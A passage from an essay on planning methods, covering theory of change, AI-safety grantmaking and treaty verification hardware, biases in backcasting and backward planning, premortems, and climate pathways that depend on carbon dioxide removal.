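| Assumption | Why the group expects this to work | Poor health is holding children back, and parents will accept treatment |

Choosing indicators is often the hardest part. Some groups suggest immunisation as an indicator of good health, for example, but immunisation is an earlier step in the chain, and a child can have every vaccine and still be ill. Other groups choose test scores because they already have the data, even when their programme was never meant to raise scores.

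Anderson also wants every precondition to be necessary, which is more than most groups can establish.

### One organisation's share

The finished map resembles a backcast, and the two methods differ mainly in how people use it. In *An Introduction to Theory of Change*, Anderson has the group decide which preconditions it will take responsibility for, usually only a few. A job-training charity needs a stable economy but can't produce one, so it has to treat it as an assumption. But a backcaster describing how a whole country reaches full employment would have to explain how the country gets a stable economy.

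What counts as an assumption therefore depends on who is planning. A hardware laboratory can only assume that the United States wants a deal with China, but a president can decide whether it does.

This division of labour is reasonable, but it lets an organisation treat the hardest part of the problem as an assumption while doing its own part perfectly. If every AI charity assumes that somebody else will persuade governments, all of their theories could look sound, but none of the results would follow. A backcast of the whole route would show that nobody was doing that work.

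### What charities and aid agencies learned

The method's clearest benefit is showing colleagues that they disagree. *Theory of Change Review* (James, 2011) drew on 32 interviews for the British charity Comic Relief, in which people often said the process had exposed differences and given them a common understanding of their work. One group Anderson advised wanted residents to control local housing investment, but its members gave several different answers when Anderson asked why this mattered and how it would happen.

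Writing the chain down also exposes it to criticism. Valters (2014), in *Theories of Change in International Development*, studied the Asia Foundation's programmes in Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. In the Philippines, the foundation argued that better relations between communities and the security forces would make violence rarer and less severe. A sceptic can then ask whether the violence is what causes the bad relations. Staff often found the process helpful because it gave them more freedom to explain their work than the aid industry's standard planning form, the logical framework.

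The logical framework, like theory of change, was supposed to make people think. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012), written for Britain's aid ministry, reports that many practitioners believed it had become a superficial contractual exercise. Staff interviewed at 25 organisations warned that the same would happen to theory of change if funders made it compulsory. By 2014, according to Valters, most donors required a theory of change.

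Valters found that some of the resulting theories "spoke more to donor interests than to the ground realities" of the people the programmes affected. Organisations have an incentive to write such theories, because one that admits it can't predict the effects of its work may lose the grant to one that sounds certain. James found that most of the organisations in poorer countries had adopted the method because of a funder or an international affiliate, and that many groups never looked at their theory again.

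Two reviews of health programmes suggest that theories of change often lack their most important parts. *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) covered 62 papers, of which 44 displayed or described a theory. Seven of the 44 stated assumptions and four gave indicators. Two of the 62 papers explained how the theory helped staff to monitor the programme while it was running. *Improving child health service interventions through a Theory of Change* (Jones, Paterson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 10 of 38 studies stated assumptions and 10 discussed refining the theory over time. In nine cases the theory seems to have been written after the programme, when its writers could fit it to the results.

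These figures probably exaggerate the neglect, because a team can revise its theory without mentioning this in a journal. Some teams do revise their theories. *Using Theories of Change to inform implementation of health systems research* describes three, in Bangladesh, India and Uganda, that did so halfway through, after two years of experience. But a funder can limit what a team is willing to reconsider. *Acceptability and perceived impact of a mental health and disability programme* reports that a programme in Ghana added help for civil society groups after its first six months, but never changed the outcomes it was working towards, which came from the funder's own theory.

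### Theories of victory and intermediate goals

AI safety funders face an extra difficulty because nobody agrees on the long-term result. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes policy priorities as depending on a theory of change, which depends on a view of the problem and the available options. A funder who expects dangerous AI in two years will want to fund different work from one who expects it in thirty, even if both reason perfectly.

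Strategists therefore begin with a theory of victory for humanity as a whole, which has much the same structure as a backcast. They use it to derive intermediate goals, or milestones, such as better security at AI companies. A funder chooses one of these goals, and a grantee explains in its theory of change how its work would help reach that goal. Convergence Analysis prefers to start from victory rather than from a list of catastrophes, because it is easier to design a strategy that achieves one outcome than one that avoids many.

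In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a survey of people in the field about such goals. In late 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird had sent it to 229 people they considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. They also described their own theories of victory and estimated the risk from AI and the arrival date of transformative AI.

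Räuker and Aird sorted theories of victory into five types, which give funders different amounts of guidance. As Convergence Analysis points out, people can work towards strong international regulation in many circumstances, but a victory that relies on technical safety being easy is possible only if it turns out to be easy.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered before most governments took advanced AI seriously. It also measured approval, which is weaker evidence than it might seem, because two people may approve of the same goal based on different theories of victory, and neither may have checked the steps from the goal to victory. The organisers chose whom to ask, so people who doubted that AI was a serious danger had little chance to object.

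Large funders often state their aims as areas of work. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving that November, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Such a list is practical for applicants and lets people with different theories of victory apply for the same money. It is less helpful for learning which result would persuade the funder to leave an area.

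The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also makes grants, came closer to backward mapping in a research agenda it published in 2025. Its alignment team proposed to sketch the complete argument a developer would need to show that an AI system is safe, find the gaps in that argument, and pay specialists from other fields to work on them. A mathematician can then work on one gap without needing a view on the future of AI as a whole.

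### Paying for work that will probably fail

Plans that depend on a long chain of steps usually fail at one of them. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued in a 2016 essay, "Hits-based Giving", that philanthropists should accept this. He thought giving could work like venture capital, where an investor can lose money on most companies and still do well if one becomes enormous. Philanthropists don't need votes or profits, so they can support ideas that governments and companies consider too risky. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the early research on the contraceptive pill.

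Suppose a foundation can make a safe grant of $1 million that reliably does $2 million worth of good, or a risky one with a 10% chance of doing $50 million worth. The risky grant does $5 million worth of good on average. If the foundation makes ten independent risky grants, there is a 35% chance that they all fail, but it should still prefer them to safe ones.

The argument is weaker if the grants would all fail for the same reason. Ten grants for different verification devices all depend on governments wanting an agreement. If there is a 15% chance that governments will want one, there is at least an 85% chance that all ten grants will achieve nothing, however good the engineering. A funder who wants to diversify needs grants based on different theories of victory.

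A funder that backs long shots is also hard to tell from one with poor judgement. If each grant has a one in ten chance of success, there is still a 12% chance that the first twenty all fail. If poor judgement lowers the odds to one in fifty, that chance is 67%. Twenty failures are therefore some evidence of poor judgement but not proof, and with AI the foundation may not have time to try another twenty grants. Evidence from the early links of each causal chain can help much sooner.

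Karnofsky warned against expecting to justify every grant fully in writing, because some of the best opportunities rest on judgements that are hard to explain. That is a fair objection to demanding proof in advance, but a funder can still write down what would change its mind.

### A grant worked backward

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the verification equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, and that he had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. A hypothetical case of a foundation considering a $3 million grant to a laboratory can show how a theory of change would work here.

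The laboratory wants to build a device that attaches to a data centre's cables and records the work going in and out. The owner declares what the chips were doing. Inspectors then choose pieces of recorded work at random, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the answers. If 1% of the work is secret training, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one piece of it.

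The foundation starts with the agreement and works back to the prototype.

| Precondition | Assumption | What would make the foundation stop |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China limit AI training and can check each other | Both will want a limit, and distrust is the main obstacle | By January 2029 neither has paid for any verification work, or they agree on a method that doesn't need the device |
| Both allow the device into their data centres | It can expose cheating without exposing secrets | Security experts from either country conclude that no version could be acceptable |
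| Factories make enough devices and owners install them | The device is cheap and fits existing equipment | It would add more than 1% to the cost of a data centre |
| Skilled attackers can't fool it | Hiding a training run is difficult and expensive | Attackers hide one, and the laboratory can't close the gap within six months |
| A prototype can recognise undeclared work | Repeating honest work gives nearly the same answer | After a year, honest work still fails more than one check in a million |

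The last threshold has to be about this strict to keep false alarms rare. AI chips don't always produce identical answers, because they may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors have to tolerate these small differences without letting cheating go undetected. If honest work failed one check in a thousand, 300 checks a day would produce a false alarm on 26% of days, and governments would soon either ignore the alarms or accuse each other of cheating. At one in a million, a data centre would have a false alarm about once every nine years.

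The foundation can pay for the prototype and the attacks on it, but engineers and officials elsewhere have to do the rest. Suppose the foundation estimates a 40% chance that the prototype works. Assuming each earlier step succeeds, it then estimates a 50% chance that the device survives attack, 60% that it reaches production in time, 50% that both governments find it acceptable, and 15% that they want an agreement. The chance that every step succeeds is 0.9%. If there is a two-thirds chance that someone else would have built an equally good device, the grant has a 0.3% chance of making the difference, at an expected cost of $1 billion per success.

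Paying in stages lowers the cost. If the foundation spends $1 million on the prototype and releases the other $2 million only if it works, the average cost falls to $1.8 million, or $600 million per success. Early tests are therefore valuable beyond their results, because the foundation can use them to decide when to withhold further funding.

Whether $600 million is a good price for an agreement depends on the stakes. If an agreement reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average, at $7.50 each. Almost no charity saves lives for so little. If the chance of governments wanting an agreement were 1.5% instead of 15%, the cost would rise to $75 a life, but the grant would look just as attractive.

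With stakes this high, the calculation will almost always favor continuing, even when one of its assumptions is badly wrong. The foundation should therefore write the table's observations into the grant agreement before work begins, and ask someone with no stake in the laboratory to judge whether they have occurred.

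## Motivated path-finding: when a fixed goal bends the assumptions

Motivated path-finding means adjusting assumptions until a path to the goal appears, then treating that path as evidence that the goal is within reach. Planners who use backcasting face this temptation because they choose the goal first. If no path leads to it, they can change an assumption and look again.

One argument against backcasting is that a fixed goal can bias the assumptions used to reach it. Planners hold the goal constant and search only until they find a path to it. When a path falls short, they change whichever assumption is hardest to disprove, usually one about political will or future technology. Readers then see a complete path and conclude that the goal is closer than they had thought. If this argument is right, a backcast will look much the same whether or not its goal is reachable.

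### How an assumption absorbs the difficulty

A hypothetical city wants to replace the gas boilers in 100,000 homes with heat pumps within 14 years. It has 200 installers, and each can convert 20 homes a year. Its planners write three drafts of a plan.

| Draft | Installers | Homes per installer each year | Homes converted in 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 200 | 20 | 56,000 |
| More training | 300 | 20 | 84,000 |
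| A faster heat pump | 300 | 24 | 100,800 |

Local colleges know how many people they can train, so the planners can't push the number of installers far beyond 300. But nobody knows how quickly a worker could fit a heat pump that no company has designed yet, so the planners rely on the new design for the last 16,000 homes. Critics say that climate pathways rely on carbon removal in the same way. In AI roadmaps, the uncertain assumption is more often that governments will be willing to cooperate.

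The figure of 24 should make a reader suspicious because it almost exactly matches the 23.8 that the goal requires. If the council brought the deadline forward by two years, the planners would need 27.8. If they then raised their estimate to 28, the estimate was never really a forecast. Critics can test any backcast by changing its goal in this way. The steps in the plan should change with the goal, but its predictions about the world should stay the same unless the planners also propose something that would alter them, such as paying for research into heat pumps.

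Stopping at the first draft that seems to work makes the problem worse. Suppose the planners mistake an unworkable draft for a workable one 10% of the time. If they keep writing new drafts for an impossible goal, and their mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of the first 20 will seem to work. Someone who sees only that draft can't tell how many came before it.

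A path is therefore stronger evidence that a goal is reachable if the planners would often have failed to find one for an unreachable goal. Suppose a reader thinks a goal has a 30% chance of being reachable. If the planners find paths to 95% of reachable goals and 90% of unreachable ones, their success should raise the reader's estimate only to 31%. If they work under stricter rules and find paths to 80% of reachable goals and 20% of unreachable ones, their success should raise it to 63%.

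### In defence of a fixed goal

A fixed goal does no harm if other people can check the steps. A mathematician who badly wants to prove a theorem may keep trying until something works, but colleagues can check the proof line by line. Hard goals often require paths that nobody has looked for, and a planner who gives up at the first obstacle won't find them. Lovins worked backward from a goal, yet he estimated energy demand better than most official forecasters, who had no unusual goal to defend but made their own assumptions about growth.

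This defence works well for the number of installers, less well for the undiscovered heat pump, and least well for political will. A good plan may help create the support it needs, but its writers then have to explain who would change their minds and why, without using the plan's existence as the explanation.

Some planners also bend their assumptions knowingly. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, replied to an article that blamed bad business forecasts largely on executives' honest optimism, arguing that it underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. He and his colleagues had compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for errors in the forecast costs and use of transport projects, and the political explanations fitted best. A group campaigning for an AI treaty has something to gain from making it look practical. Still, *AI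 2040* gives low odds that governments would adopt its plan, which is hard to explain as salesmanship.

### Does working backward make people optimistic?

Psychologists have tested part of the worry on much smaller plans. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports four experiments on whether the direction of planning affects when people expect to finish a task. People usually expect to finish sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks have taken them longer before. The researchers told some participants to plan backward from the last step, told others to plan forward from the first, and gave the rest no instructions about order. The table shows how long before the deadline each group expected to finish.

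| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing an imagined paper | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A project of their own | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A project of their own | 187 adults recruited online | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

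Backward planners expected to finish later in all four experiments. In the last one, the researchers followed up after two weeks, when 125 people had completed their projects. Forward planners had expected to finish 3.9 days early on average but finished only 2.0 days early. Backward planners had expected to finish 2.8 days early and finished 2.6 days early, so their predictions were only slightly optimistic. This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that working backward by itself makes people careless about difficulty.

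Why backward planning helped is less clear. Wiese and colleagues suspected that planning in an unfamiliar order interrupts the smooth story of success people usually tell themselves, so they notice more obstacles. Backward planners expected more trouble in the two experiments with imagined tasks, but not significantly more in the two with real projects. The combined analysis reports such an effect across all four experiments, but it gives nearly the same effect sizes for the first and fourth on every measure. This doesn't fit their separate results and looks like a copying mistake.

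Another possibility is that backward planners think about the deadline first, which pulls their estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring explains everything, but if it explains much, the result is less reassuring for backcasters. Moving an estimate towards the deadline corrects it when people expect to finish earlier than they will, but someone planning for 2040 might be drawn towards 2040 even when a realistic answer would be 2060.

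The experiments couldn't have detected that mistake. Participants who imagined writing a paper could only predict finishing between 14 days early and exactly on time. In the third experiment, the researchers excluded 17 people who expected to miss their deadlines. The comparison with actual results also leaves out everyone who hadn't finished after two weeks, who may have been among the most overoptimistic. The study is therefore good evidence of how much time people think they will have to spare, but not of whether they would recognise an impossible goal.

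### Confidence and effort

Other researchers found that backward planning made people more confident. In five experiments reported in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) asked students to plan for exams, job interviews and similar goals. *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests* (Iasevoli, 2018) describes two of the experiments. In one, 53 American students arranged 15 activities to prepare for a real exam. In the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school did the same for an imagined interview at their dream company. In both, those who worked backward said they would put in more effort.

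Across the experiments, backward planners were also more likely to expect success and felt less pressed for time, but only when the goal was complex. *Trying to Get Ahead?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests this may be because people who plan from the end assume that their efforts succeeded, whereas people who plan from the present have to consider what might stop them. Critics of backcasting have a very similar concern.

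These findings are compatible with the ones about finishing times. A planner could decide that a treaty will take longer than expected and also become surer that governments will sign it. The students' confidence may have been justified, because the backward planners in one experiment went on to score better in their exam, and studying harder is likely to improve a student's mark. The same boost in confidence would be much harder to justify for someone writing a backcast, because working harder on it has very little effect on whether two governments reach an agreement.

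Later attempts to extend the result have been mixed. In a master's thesis from Vienna, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, Ünlü (2024) had 104 people put 19 tasks in order for a company event one or six months away. Whether they planned forward or backward had no overall effect on motivation, expectation of success or time pressure. Backward planners rated the job more difficult, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.4 for forward planners. They were also less confident of success when the event was one month away, and slightly more confident when it was six months away, though the second difference was small enough to be chance. The thesis's abstract nevertheless presents higher expectations of success as a benefit of planning backward.

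Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, a thesis from Wilfrid Laurier University, tested a goal more like a vision of society. In three studies, students described the person they wanted to become, in the near or distant future, and planned how to become that person. Working backward did not make that future feel any closer. Boulton found some evidence that it raised motivation for near futures, but none for distant ones, and advised companies to be careful about promoting such exercises.

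### Explaining a future makes it seem likelier

The order of the steps may matter less than explaining how something could happen. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain or imagine it. Koehler proposes that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they look for evidence that supports it, interpret evidence in its favor, and neglect the alternatives.

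*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes the experiment that first demonstrated the effect. Participants read the case history of a psychiatric patient and wrote an explanation of why the patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide. Although they knew the event was hypothetical and had learned nothing new about the patient, they judged it more likely than did people who hadn't explained it. Other researchers found the same effect with elections and sporting events, and in one study it was still present a week later.

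Backcasters do this deliberately, as the participants in RAND's workshop did when they looked back from 2045. But forecasters who write detailed stories do it too, so someone who has just spent months on a disaster scenario may also believe in it too strongly. The effect is a reason to distrust the confidence of anyone who has worked out a single future in detail, whether they worked backward or forward.

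This overconfidence probably affects readers as well as writers. Summarising earlier research, Tešić and Hahn write that explaining an event increases confidence in it. Some increase may be justified, since a reader who thought a goal was impossible should think again after seeing a credible path to it. The mistake is to become more confident than the path warrants, as people did when they had learned nothing new about a patient.

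Hirt and Markman also tested a remedy. In three experiments, some participants explained one outcome and others explained two. Explaining a second outcome removed the bias, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, because people then began to think of further possibilities on their own. The remedy worked only if they found the second outcome plausible. A backcaster could therefore write a second story in which governments take the same steps but reach a different outcome that readers would find plausible.

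### From essays to treaties

We can learn little about plans for whole societies from the experiments on planning direction. A student writing an essay controls most of the work, has written essays before and knows the deadline is realistic. A government negotiating limits on AI has none of these advantages. Wiese and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether backward planning helps groups. They suggest it may help most with distant projects, because people picture the distant future in simpler terms and so have more to correct. Boulton's and Ünlü's results give that idea little support, although neither measured whether predictions came true.

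The explanation effect is more relevant because researchers found it in judgements about events that participants couldn't control, and people reading a backcast make the same kind of judgement. There is also some evidence from large projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) argues that executives who forecast by studying the details of their own project tend to underestimate its costs. They anchor on the project's plan, which people almost always see as the realistic or most likely case. Railway planners eventually see their error when costs exceed the budget, but the author of a 20-year plan for AI may never get such a clear correction.

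### Writing the whole story out

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a test for AI policies called "scenario scrutiny". Someone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next. The writer should also ask whether every government and company is already doing what best serves its interests, and explain in the story why any of them isn't. The group lists six weaknesses that the test can expose.

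| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Applause lights, or appeals to popular values with little content | Calling for "democratic" international development of AI without saying how it would work |
| Bad analogies | Retraining workers, as after earlier waves of automation, when AI could do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to advanced AI without knowing what to do afterwards |
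| Optimistic assumptions | Expecting countries to sign an agreement and not look for ways out of it |
| Inconsistencies | Relying on inspection equipment before anyone has developed it |
| Missing the main problem | Relying on liability law when a company must risk either losing control of its AI or losing its lead |

Optimistic assumptions are the weakness closest to motivated path-finding, and a good way to find them is to ask whether the people in a plan would be acting in their own interests. But one reader objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. This objection makes the test easier to evade, because a writer whose plan needs a president to act against his apparent interests can reply that presidents sometimes do so.

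Failing the test is also more informative than passing it, because a writer who is determined to find a path will seldom fail. The group calls it "a big red flag" if someone can't write a plausible story in which their policy solves the hard problems, but accepts that writing one isn't enough. It compares the story to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a builder without a blueprint, but shouldn't hire a builder just for having one.

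A question in one of the group's footnotes would be harder to evade: how far did people proposing a small policy have to twist the future they expected before the policy made a difference? Writers of large plans could answer it too. The city's planners would have to report that they needed 100 more installers and a product that doesn't exist, and the council would learn much more from that than from hearing that the planners had found a path.

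The AI Futures Project warns that its method can create "illusory confidence", in which writers become surer of their views because they have been specific, even though they are still confused about the parts they skipped. It also warns that writers may focus too much on one future because they have pictured it in such detail, which is the explanation effect again. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points and showing them to outsiders. The group believes that writing scenarios still clears up more confusion than abstract argument does. That seems likely, but the group offers no evidence.

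### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is a quicker way to look for weaknesses. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After a team reads its plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure and reads them out in turn, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. Klein hoped this would make it safe for people with doubts to speak. In one military project, someone who had been silent until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

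Klein supported the idea with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and two colleagues, in which participants who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, but Klein wrote that imagining this improves people's ability to identify causes correctly by 30%. Collins points out the mistake in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence.

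Later studies provide better support. Collins describes one in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in small teams, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts then rated the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed as usual. They were also better at spotting serious problems that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It judged the technique very effective, though it was already promoting premortems as good practice.

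Premortems also make people less confident. In another experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagining that a computer security plan had failed with imagining that it had succeeded. Only imagining failure changed students' confidence compared with an unrelated task. This seems to be evidence against the explanation effect, which predicts that explaining the plan's success would make students more confident, but the experiment had only 53 students in three groups and could easily have missed a modest effect.

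Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and a premortem would presumably lower confidence in a good plan too. The students who assessed the lockdown also regained the most confidence after suggesting solutions. This is a danger for backcasters, because proposing a solution to every problem may just be more motivated path-finding.

The largest study, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), found a further drawback in four experiments with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident but no more likely to act to improve their results. They tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. A team planning an AI treaty could similarly explain an imagined collapse by saying that the other side cheated. Even if that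 were true, the team would still have to ask why its plan depended on the other side's honesty.

Premortems carry extra risks for governments. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used them for national security strategy, warn that news of one may leak and reduce support for the plan, and that officials may use the exercise to weaken the strategy. The two therefore held theirs quietly with a trusted group and kept no written record. This probably helped people speak openly, but nobody else could check which objections they had heard or how they had answered them.

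### Checks that readers can use

Outside reviewers have less reason to protect a plan, but many will share its goal. Someone who wants an AI treaty may overestimate the chance of getting one. Planners could reduce this problem by hiding the goal. For instance, they could ask an engineer how long it would take to develop an inspection device without mentioning that the plan allows 18 months. It is harder to hide the purpose of a question about whether China would sign a treaty, so the reviewers should include some people who dislike the plan.

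Reviewers also need a standard from outside the plan. In *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg argues that they should compare a project's forecasts with the spread of results from other projects. This helps against both deliberate exaggeration and honest optimism, because planners can't easily change what happened elsewhere.

Planners should also publish the paths they abandoned. If the city's council sees all three drafts, it will know that the plan failed at present rates, and failed again with more installers, before the planners thought of a faster heat pump. The AI Futures Project helpfully published stories about policies it rejected, but readers would learn something different from early versions of Plan A that failed. The main drawback is embarrassment, though opponents might also use the failed drafts against the plan.

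Finally, planners can label each assumption as stipulated, if they are asking somebody to make it happen, or predicted, if they expect it to happen. These labels would have helped readers of *AI 2040*, but a planner could abuse them by stipulating everything difficult. Planners should therefore name the person or organisation that has to act on each stipulation, and write down each prediction before they know what value the plan needs.

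In the city's plan, training 100 more installers is a stipulation, which the council has to pay for, while the installation speed of the new heat pump is a prediction. Suppose engineers who hadn't seen the deadline estimated that an installer could fit 21 a year. The city would then convert about 88,000 homes in 14 years, not 100,000. The council could pay a company to develop a heat pump that is faster to install, or it could admit that the job will take 16 years.

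## Climate pathways built to meet a temperature target

Climate modellers have published hundreds of backcasts, and the early ones are now old enough to compare with what happened. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Modellers worked backward from those temperatures to the power stations, cars and farmland needed in each decade. Many of their pathways depend on removing huge quantities of carbon dioxide from the air later this century, using methods that barely existed when modellers adopted them. Critics say this made the targets look achievable after they no longer were.

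### From a temperature to an energy system

Most of these pathways come from integrated assessment models, computer models that join energy, economy, land and climate. Sognnaes, Gambhir and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-model analysis of long-term emissions and warming implications*, describe the majority of scenarios for cutting emissions as backcasting, because modellers fix the climate target first. The procedure is roughly as follows:

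1. Convert the temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit. This is possible because warming depends mainly on how much they have emitted altogether, not on when.
2. Assume how population and the economy will grow and what each technology will cost.
3. Find the cheapest way to meet the demand for energy within the budget, usually by putting a price on carbon across the whole economy and raising it until emissions fall far enough.
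4. Read off the energy system, such as how much coal, solar power and farmland the world uses in 2040.

A typical model minimises the sum over all years of *C*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *C*ₜ is the cost in year *t* and *r* is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later costs. The sum of *E*ₜ − *R*ₜ over those years must not exceed the carbon budget *B*, where *E*ₜ is the carbon dioxide people emit in year *t* and *R*ₜ is the amount they remove.

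Under that rule, a tonne emitted today and a tonne removed in sixty years cancel out. Suppose it costs $50 to avoid emitting a tonne now and $300 to remove one in sixty years. At a discount rate of 5%, the later cost counts as only $16 (300 ÷ 1.05⁶⁰), so the cheapest pathway is to emit now and remove later. At 2% it counts as $91, so cutting emissions now is cheaper. The choice of discount rate can therefore lead to a pathway with a lot of removal, even if the modeller did not intend to favour it.

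The definition of the end state has a similar effect. A Carbon Brief guest post on avoiding "unfair and risky" scenarios explains that modellers usually set a target for 2100 and look for the cheapest way to meet it, regardless of how much warming occurs before then. A pathway can therefore exceed 1.5°C for decades (an "overshoot") and still meet the target.

### What each year of delay costs

In a 2018 special report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated that people could emit about 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of that year and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They were emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fall to zero in a straight line, the total is half the starting rate multiplied by the number of years, so emissions would have to reach zero within 2 ×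 580 ÷ 42, or 27.6, years.

The table shows what happens if emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes until the cuts begin. The last column covers the case where emissions fall only as fast as they would have if cuts had begun in 2018, and people later remove the excess. All quantities are in billions of tonnes.

| Cuts begin | Budget left | Years to reach zero | Cut each year | Or removal needed later |
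|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 580 | 27.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 412 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 168 |
| 2026 | 244 | 11.6 | 3.6 | 336 |
| 2030 | 76 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 504 |

Each year of delay takes two years off the time available for the decline, so the date for reaching zero moves a year earlier, for example from 2045 to 2044. The budget itself is also uncertain. The IPCC's 2018 figure was about 300 billion tonnes larger than its previous estimates implied, or about seven years of emissions. That revision made the target look more attainable, although it came from climate science rather than anything governments had done.

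### How removal entered the pathways

In 2007 the IPCC reported that emissions had to peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. Its next assessment, in 2014, included pathways that met the same limit with emissions in 2030 higher than they were then. Geden (2015), in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, pointed out that modellers had avoided the old deadline by adding carbon dioxide removal in the second half of the century. The newer pathways also needed emissions cuts of 6% a year, although advisers had once considered more than 3% infeasible.

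The method they relied on most was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Farmers grow plants, which absorb carbon dioxide. A power station burns the plants, captures the carbon dioxide and pumps it underground. BECCS appeals to a cost-minimising modeller because it both supplies energy and removes carbon.

*Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) examined the scenarios in the 2014 assessment. Of the 116 consistent with keeping warming below 2°C, 101 required the world, at some point after 2050, to remove more carbon dioxide than it emitted. BECCS often absorbed as much as 1,000 billion tonnes over the century, roughly doubling the carbon budget.

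Skeptical Science's *The Road to Two Degrees, Part One* reports a count by the climate scientist Kevin Anderson. Of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying within 2°C, 344 assumed large-scale carbon removal. In the other 56, emissions peaked in 2010. Emissions did not peak that year, so by the time Anderson published the figures in 2015, every scenario in the set that was still possible relied on removal.

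Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, wrote that the energy crops needed for carbon removal would typically take up one to two times the area of India, and that only one large demonstration plant existed. They called removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" because poor communities that emit little would suffer most if it failed. They did not want to abandon removal, but thought governments should plan to cut emissions on the assumption that it would not work at scale.

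A 1.5°C target increased the reliance. Every pathway in the IPCC's 2018 report that met it with little or no overshoot removed between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. One of the report's four illustrative pathways used no BECCS and removed carbon only through forests and other land, but it assumed that people would use about a third less energy in 2050 than in 2010. Modellers could therefore meet the 1.5°C target without BECCS, but they had to make another assumption that many people would find just as hard to believe.

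If carbon removal falls short of what a pathway assumes, the harm to the pathway depends on the size of the shortfall. *The climate implications of failing to manage carbon* tests this on scenarios that meet the 1.5°C target with limited overshoot. It covers all the carbon that people capture or remove, including carbon captured at fossil-fuel plants. The median scenario reaches net zero in 2050, when removal balances the remaining emissions.

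| Share of planned capture and removal not delivered | Median year of net zero |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2050 |
| 10% | 2053 |
| 20% | 2059 |
| 30% | 2092 |

The pathways can tolerate a modest shortfall in carbon dioxide removal but not a large one, and a large one is quite possible. According to Resilience's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* (2026), people now remove 2.2 billion tonnes a year and would have to remove four times as much, 8.75 billion, by 2050 to have a chance of returning to 1.5°C. Nearly all of today's removal comes from planting and managing forests. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Robust policies needed for effective carbon dioxide removal* puts the share from all other methods combined at 0.1%. If forests continued to absorb the same amount, the other methods would have to grow about 3,000-fold to supply the rest, or by 40% a year for 24 years.

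### The charge of prevarication

Geden thought politicians would stop listening to climate advisers who declared that 2°C was out of reach. Advisers could be pragmatic and find another way to meet the target, but that would let politicians carry on as before. The usual message was that time was running out but the world could still meet the target if it acted now, which Geden called "scientific nonsense".

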